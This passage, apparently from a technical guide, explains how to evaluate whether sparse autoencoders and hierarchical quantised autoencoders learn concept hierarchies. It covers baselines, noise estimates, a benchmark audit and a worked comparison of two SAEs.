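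High usage can be just as misleading. In one of Bohra and Bohra's variants, all 256 first-level codes were in use, with a perplexity of 217. But its levels were highly correlated and its collision rate was 50%, meaning many products shared a full sequence with another product. The version they chose had a perplexity of only 102 and a collision rate of 4.3%. *Continuous First, Discrete Later* (2026) reports a speech model that used all 4,096 of its codes, although the vectors varied along only about 4 of their 512 dimensions.

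Nor does this check reveal what the information is about. It gives the arbitrary top and the true-group top the same 2 bits.

#### Reconstruction from the upper levels alone

To test what each level contributes, you can encode an input, keep the top few levels, sample the lower ones from the prior given those levels, and decode. Repeating this with one more level kept each time shows which levels add the content. In Kuzina and Tomczak's 29-level model, keeping the top ten levels instead of the top five raised similarity to the original from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. A VQ-VAE without a prior can't sample its lower levels this way, so it needs a separate decoder for its top codes.

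In the example with 16 animals, suppose each animal's vector is the sum of a direction for its group and a direction of its own, with all directions orthogonal and of length one. The best reconstruction from a top code is the average of the animals that share it. The explained variance is 0 for the empty top, 0.11 for the arbitrary top and 0.56 for the true groups, so this check can distinguish models that perplexity cannot. Matryoshka SAEs apply the same idea during training through their nested loss.

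However, the result depends on what varies most in the data. Suppose the animals in each arbitrary set also share a background colour, along a direction of length 2. The arbitrary top level then explains 0.68 of the variance, while the true groups explain only 0.20. A model with a blurred thumbnail at the top level would do well on this test for the same reason.

Training too strongly for this check may instead leave the lower levels with too little information. Takida and colleagues found training unstable when they added loss terms that pushed every partial sum of codes to approximate the encoder's output. They suspect that these terms put too much information into the top levels, which may have caused the lower ones to collapse.

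#### Swapping a level between inputs

One test is to encode two inputs, then decode the top level of one with the lower levels of the other. If the top level holds the general content, swapping it between a dog and a bird should change the kind of animal but keep details such as colour and pose. A similar method from Zhao and colleagues resamples one level at random, so it needs no second input.

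They used it to examine their own design, the variational ladder autoencoder, which connects higher levels to the image through deeper networks. On MNIST, the bottom level controlled stroke width, the middle level controlled the digit's width and tilt, and the top level mostly controlled which digit appeared. On photographs of celebrities, the third of four levels controlled the person's identity, while the top level controlled pose and general structure. The levels had clearly different roles, but pose is not a more general category than identity. The design sorts features by how complex a network they need, which need not match how general they are.

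Swapping tests whether the decoder uses a level, not what the level contains. In the true-group model, the bottom code already identifies the animal, so the decoder may ignore the top code. A swap would then change nothing, even though the top code holds 2 bits of information about the group. If the decoder does use both codes, a swap can pair "bird" at the top with "poodle" at the bottom. That pair never occurred in training, so the output may be meaningless.

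In some hierarchical VAEs, the decoder receives only the bottom variables, so swapping the top while keeping those variables fixed can't affect the output, whatever the top contains. The evaluator should instead keep the lower levels' noise fixed and recompute their variables from the new top. Someone also has to judge what changed in the output, by eye or with a trained classifier.

#### Agreement with known groups

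If the true groups are labeled, an evaluator can compute the mutual information between the top code and those groups. Of the four checks, only this one is certain to distinguish the arbitrary top level from the true groups in the example, whatever the animals look like.

A simpler score is purity, the share of items under a code that belong to its most common category. *LQ-Rec* (2026), a product recommender, applies it to items that share their first few codes. Purity rises with the number of shared codes and reaches 100% at 16. Some of that rise is automatic, because longer shared sequences leave fewer items in each group, and a group of one is always pure. In the example, the bottom code has a purity of 100% in all three models. The product groups themselves are more informative. In one, lipsticks and eye shadows share a first code but differ in the second. The system trains its codes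 only to predict a customer's next item, not to reconstruct item content, so such groups can appear without reconstruction.

An evaluator who knows which inputs should agree may not need labels. Bohra and Bohra checked whether a product description kept its first code after rewording or translation. When 80% of the training data was English, 89.0% of reworded English descriptions kept it, compared with 28.3% of Spanish translations and 7.7% of Japanese ones. Training on equal shares of the three languages raised the first-level perplexity (the effective number of codes) for Spanish from 30 to 42, but agreement fell to 6.6%. Training on English alone gave the best agreement for Spanish, 67.6%. Machine translation may account for some of the mismatch, but the comparison shows that an evaluator can't use higher perplexity as a substitute for agreement.

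Better agreement may also reduce reconstruction quality. Colombo and Ayoughi (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Hyperbolic Residual-Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, moved residual quantisation into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that can represent trees with little distortion. They report a clear trade-off, with ordinary quantisation still better for pure compression and their method better suited to codes that should form a hierarchy. They claim improved structure mainly over simpler hyperbolic versions, so their results are weaker evidence that hyperbolic codes are better organised than ordinary ones.

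The agreement score may be low because the top level has found a sensible grouping that the labels don't describe, such as the background colours above. A high score doesn't guarantee that the lower levels refine the top level's grouping. To test whether they do, the evaluator needs labels for subgroups, such as dog breeds, and should measure how much information the second code adds about the breed once the first code is known.

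## Add baselines, estimate noise and reach a verdict

Suppose an SAE gets an absorption score of 0.05. Before calling that good, an evaluator needs to know what a model with no learned hierarchy would score on the same test, and how much the score would change if they ran the test again.

### SAEs with random parts

In the second half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part left random, then ran the usual evaluations on them. If those evaluations detect whether an SAE has learned a model's features, fully trained SAEs should score much better than these. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160. Sparse probing uses the single best latent, and causal editing is the RAVEL test.

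| SAE | What stays random | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each latent's direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Every latent's direction | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that decide when each latent fires, though not its threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

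The paper's headline results compare trained SAEs with the best baseline on each measure. The baselines reach an explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85 for trained SAEs, an interpretability score of 0.87 against 0.90, a sparse probing score of 0.69 against 0.72, and a causal editing score of 0.73 against 0.72. No single baseline matches all four of these baseline scores. The frozen decoder, for example, is the best baseline on sparse probing but explains far less variance than a trained SAE.

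The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature's exact direction is below 1 in $10^{315}$. But a latent can be useful without pointing exactly along a feature. A unit vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. The main "starts with S" latent had about the same cosine with its probe in the first-letter test. When the team raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, while sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

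So the baselines show that scores on several popular tests barely change when most of each direction is random. This is partly because both decoder baselines learn freely when to fire, and the interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on firing. The baselines don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

Saying that the frozen variants "match" trained SAEs also somewhat overstates these results. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs beat them by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of sparse probing and 20 of 30 of causal editing. Each comparison used three training runs per model, so some of the other gaps may be real but too small to detect.

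None of these measures tests a hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues did not run the absorption test on their baselines, so an evaluator who wants that comparison has to run the test themselves.

### What a structural score must beat

A high score is evidence of a hierarchy only if a model without the hierarchy, but otherwise as similar as possible, scores clearly worse. The right comparison depends on the test.

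The simplest baseline is an SAE with random weights and thresholds set to give the same L0 as the trained SAE. Chanin built one for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. On sae-probes, a large version of sparse probing, the random SAE scored 0.745, compared with 0.881 for the trained one. Using 0.5 as the baseline would therefore make even the random SAE appear to have learned a good deal.

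He also kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each latent fired as before but contributed another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while the causal editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Shuffling is an easy way to check whether a test uses directions at all. The seven graph scores for parent-child links don't use them, so they would stay the same even if every direction were wrong.

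Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder scored 0.55 on causal editing, well above Chanin's shuffled decoder. The SAEs differ in other ways, but a higher score for the frozen decoder makes sense because an encoder trained with random directions can adapt to them. A frozen baseline is therefore usually harder to beat than one made by randomising a finished SAE.

For parent-child links, the natural baseline is to keep the latents and shuffle the families. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true children in each WordNet family with children from other families, keeping family sizes the same where possible. None of the 500 shuffles gave as strong a correlation as the real families on either of their two main measures. The smallest possible p-value with 500 shuffles is 1/501, or about 0.002. A different measure, at the later of their two layers, was not clearly better than chance (p = 0.108), which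 shows that a measure can fail this test.

Shuffling controls only for the properties it holds fixed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their shuffled families did not jointly match the real ones on word frequency, hierarchy depth or spelling similarity. Frequency matters most for links based on co-firing. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares each candidate latent with others that fire about equally often, and the same comparison would work for a candidate parent.

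A baseline can also score well for a bad reason. In an SAE with random directions, many latents may each carry a little of the "starts with S" direction. Because no single latent dominates, the original absorption rate could be near zero even though no latent detects the letter. If a baseline has low absorption, the evaluator should check its recall before concluding that the test is useless.

### An audit of the benchmark

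The structural test itself may be unreliable. In May 2026 Chanin audited six evaluations from SAEBench in three ways.

To measure noise, he ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any spread came from the evaluation. With five latents, sae-probes scores averaged 0.800, with a standard deviation of 0.002. With 50 latents removed, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) scores averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021, nearly a quarter of the mean.

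He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench to check whether the scores measure quality, and compared each score with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true features. Sparse probing had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 with this match, depending on the task. TPP had a correlation of about zero at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) had a correlation of 0.65 when the test removed ten latents, the usual setting, but −0.64 when it removed 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at the larger setting. Even at the usual setting, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

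Finally, Chanin tracked the scores during training and compared SAEs with each other. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP got worse as training went on, so choosing an SAE by either score would favour one that had hardly trained. He recommends using neither metric.

That advice weakens some of the earlier evidence about structure. SCR and TPP were two of the five SAEBench tests on which Matryoshka SAEs led, and two of the four on which end-to-end SAEs did notably worse. The absorption results in those comparisons don't depend on SCR or TPP.

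#### Similar SAEs are hard to tell apart

The most reliable score in the audit was sae-probes. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five for the standard sparse probing test, and tunes its probes by cross-validation. Even so, it separated variants of one design poorly.

Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants three times each. The variants differed only in how many nested groups they used at each training step. He then divided the variation in each score into differences between variants, between runs of the same variant, and between checkpoints within a run. The choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 metrics, a share that pure noise would exceed less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven are classed in the audit as core reconstruction metrics: explained variance, mean squared error, the cosine between input and reconstruction, and the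 share of latents that ever fire. The first three of these measure nearly the same thing. The other three of the seven were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the disentanglement score from RAVEL.

This may not be entirely due to flaws in the metrics. Nobody knows how much the four variants differ in quality, and a good metric should not separate SAEs that are equally good. But given this result, a small lead on most of these tests, from one training run, is very little evidence that one SAE is better than another.

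The reliable metrics also ranked the variants differently. The variant with one nested group per step scored better on the core metrics, while the variant with two scored better on sae-probes with five latents. Repeating the experiment would probably not resolve this conflict, because both rankings were the same in all three runs.

Results from sae-probes do not settle questions about hierarchy either. In the original dog example, 10% of inputs show dogs, and the absorbed animal latent misses all of them. A probe for "animal" limited to that latent is right on 90% of inputs. A probe allowed two latents also uses the dog latent and is right on every input. Probing with five latents may therefore hide absorption that probing with one can reveal.

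### How large a difference has to be

Chanin gives a rule for comparing two SAEs that an evaluator has tested once each. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. The usual multiplier for 95% confidence would be 1.96, but an estimate of $s$ from five repeats is itself uncertain, which raises the multiplier to 2.78. The difference must therefore exceed

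$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. By the audit's formula it is about $2.27s$ with three runs per model and $1.46s$ with five. (The text of the audit gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from that formula.)

The audit left out absorption, so evaluators have to estimate the noise in its scores. SAEBench fixes its random seeds, so running the same test twice gives the same number and hides the noise. Evaluators should change the seed, split the words into training and test sets again, and retrain the probes. Karvonen and colleagues report that the absorption test takes about 33 minutes of setup and 26 minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card, for SAEs with about 16,000 latents. Five complete repeats for one SAE would therefore take about five hours.

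Some published differences would exceed the threshold even if the noise were large. For example, the gap of 0.44 between Matryoshka's and BatchTopK's absorption scores would fall below it only if the standard deviation were above 0.11.

#### Noise from training

Repeating a test on one SAE shows whether that SAE's score is reliable. A claim about an SAE design also has to hold when the SAE is retrained from a different random initialization.

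Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none.

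Reconstruction loss hardly reflects this instability. The team switched off some of the stable latents and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. An SAE could therefore gain or lose many specific latents between runs with little effect on its loss.

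The unstable latents tended to be rare and to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Child features are rarer than their parents, so links to specific latents may vary more between runs than general latents do. The first-letter test is about spelling, which is a surface pattern, and this is another reason to measure how much its results vary between runs.

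A latent that fails to reappear isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs covered much the same region of the activation space but divided it differently. A latent can also count as reappearing even though its structure has changed. The faithful and absorbed dog latents in the original example have a cosine of 0.71, just above the threshold, so the rule would treat them as the same latent. To check whether a parent-child link is stable, an evaluator should use a stricter threshold and test the link again in each SAE.

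Researchers have begun to report this variation for structural scores. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives standard deviations over three seeds for absorption, on both first letters and families of concepts. The average matters more than the best run. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) presents the best seed for each setting in its main synthetic results, then reports in an appendix that the seed can substantially change how well an SAE learns a concept. The overall trends held when the paper averaged ten seeds, but an evaluator can't assume that trends from the best seeds will always hold on average.

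Three runs per design are often too few. A permutation test calculates how often a random division of the runs into two groups would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs for each of two designs, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into equal groups, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per design, it is 2/70, or about 0.03. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 13 runs per configuration. Explained variance had a standard deviation of only about 0.001 across those runs, so even tiny differences in reconstruction were easy to detect.

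### The case for keeping the loss

That steadiness is a good reason to keep using reconstruction loss. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the spread in their explained variance was 14 times the variation between checkpoints. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Explained variance was also the only measure in Korznikov and colleagues' tests that separated trained SAEs from partly random ones every time.

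Reconstruction loss is steady, but that doesn't make it a measure of structure, as the matching pursuit results showed. It does reliably show, with little compute, when a design reconstructs clearly worse than its competitors.

A poor reconstruction also limits what the other tests can find, because they examine only what the latents capture. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of an SAE's error vector. The other half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable half. An SAE therefore probably misses some ordinary features, which could include a parent or child in the hierarchy.

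How much is missing from the reconstruction depends on the data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. On clinical text, the general SAEs left more linear structure in their errors, including structure their latents could in principle have represented. An evaluator who plans to study medical records should therefore measure the loss on medical records, and can also train a probe for the concept on the error, $x - \hat{x}$. If the probe works well, the reconstruction leaves out part of the concept, and a good absorption score applies only to the rest.

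Comparing the size of this missing part across papers is risky. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers use the name "dark matter" for several different quantities.

### A worked verdict

Two SAEs, A and B, have the same width and L0. The numbers in this example are invented, though the standard deviation of explained variance is realistic. The evaluator ran each test five times with different seeds to estimate the noise.

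| | A | B | Standard deviation | Difference needed | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.01, in favour of A |
| Absorption score (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.079 | 0.25, in favour of B |

Both differences are reliable, but they favour opposite models, and more repeats would not resolve the conflict. Counting how many standard deviations each difference spans wouldn't either, because that measures how sure we can be of a difference, not how much it matters. Explained variance has so little noise that almost any difference in it will be reliable.

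The sizes of the differences are more informative. B leaves 23% of the variance unexplained and A leaves 22%, so B's error is about 5% higher, while A's absorption score is six times B's. B is the better choice for someone who wants a latent that detects every case of a general concept, provided that its main latents also have good recall and precision. If the only goal is to replace activations with reconstructions, without inspecting the latents, A is better as long as it also does less damage to the language model's predictions.

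So far the verdict applies only to two particular SAEs. Suppose the evaluator wants to recommend B's design, and absorption has a standard deviation of 0.08 between training runs. With one run of each design, the difference in absorption would have to exceed 0.31 to support the recommendation, so 0.25 isn't enough. With five runs of each and the same averages, it would have to exceed only 0.12, and the recommendation would stand.

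A baseline could still change what the result means. If an SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.28 on absorption, B would be far better than the baseline and A would be about the same. If the frozen SAE scored 0.05 with equally good recall, B's low absorption would not be evidence that it had learned a hierarchy, although A would still have an absorption problem.

### The full procedure

1. **Fix the intended use.** The evaluator writes down what the model is for, which parent and child concepts matter, and how large a difference would affect that use. It helps to fix the tests and thresholds now. With eight independent tests at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one false difference is about 34%, so someone who picks the tests afterwards can usually find a winner.
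2. **Match L0 and width.** Each design needs several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, trained on the same data in the same order.
3. **Treat the loss as an entry condition.** The evaluator sets a minimum explained variance and a maximum increase in cross-entropy, using data from the intended use. There is no standard figure for either, but an SAE that can't beat a soft-frozen decoder on reconstruction should fail. Among the models that pass, a slightly lower loss doesn't earn extra credit.
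4. **Choose structural tests for that use.** The table below gives a starting point.
5. **Run the baselines.** Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen SAEs with the same data and settings as the candidate and giving them the same tests. For the frozen decoder, they draw the random directions to match the spread of real activations. A test of links also needs shuffled families.
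6. **Repeat the tests and the training.** Five repeats on one SAE estimate the noise in the test. Claims about a design need at least four training runs, and preferably more. Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs, with about 33,000 latents, took around three hours each on one H100 graphics processor, so five runs of two such designs would take about 30 hours.
7. **Report all scores separately.** Each score should come with its noise, its baseline, and the L0 and width of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining metrics, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide an important trade-off.

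| Intended use | Main structural evidence | Likely trap |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting every case of a general concept | The parent latent's recall on inputs with each child, and the absorption score | A latent that rarely misses because it fires on almost everything |
| Editing or removing a concept | The RAVEL disentanglement score, and the effect of switching off the parent latent on child inputs | A latent that fires correctly but has other concepts mixed into its direction |
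| Mapping which concepts belong under which | The graph scores compared with shuffled families, and people's judgements | Related concepts that are not kinds of one another |
| Using the general and detailed levels of a model separately | The information in each level, and its agreement with known groups | A top level that carries plenty of information about the wrong thing |
| Storing or transmitting activations | None | A low total error that hides damage to the model's predictions |

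### What should overturn a verdict

Evidence from the intended use should count for more than any benchmark. Suppose B has the better absorption score, but its "animal" latent misses more animals than A's in the records someone needs to search. A is then the better choice for that search. The evaluator should withdraw a verdict if the difference disappears in new training runs, at nearby L0 values or on a second hierarchy closer to the intended use.

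Another team's results can overturn the verdict of even a careful experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered SynthSAEBench's features better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did. Korznikov and colleagues ran these designs on the same benchmark with their own training settings and found the opposite. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.44 for JumpReLU. TopK, which the first comparison left out, reached 0.64. The teams used different scores as well as different settings, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal. Until someone computes both scores on both sets of SAEs, the general claim that Matryoshka recovers hierarchical features best is less secure than Matryoshka's results on absorption.

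A slightly lower loss should not change the verdict on structure, since the evaluator has already decided what loss is acceptable. A few hand-picked examples of sensible families shouldn't change it either, because even SAEs with frozen parts produce some latents that are easy to interpret.

### When the loss is enough

Loss alone is enough to reject a model, so an SAE that fails the entry condition does not need hours of absorption tests. Loss can also show that a training run has gone wrong, and it is usually enough for choosing a learning rate when the design, width and L0 stay the same. It is not enough for choosing L0, the number of nested groups or the number of encoding steps, because changing any of these can improve reconstruction while making the features worse.

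Reconstruction loss can also be enough to choose between models when only the reconstruction will be used, as in compression. If the reconstructed activations will go back into a language model, the increase in cross-entropy matters as well as the squared error.
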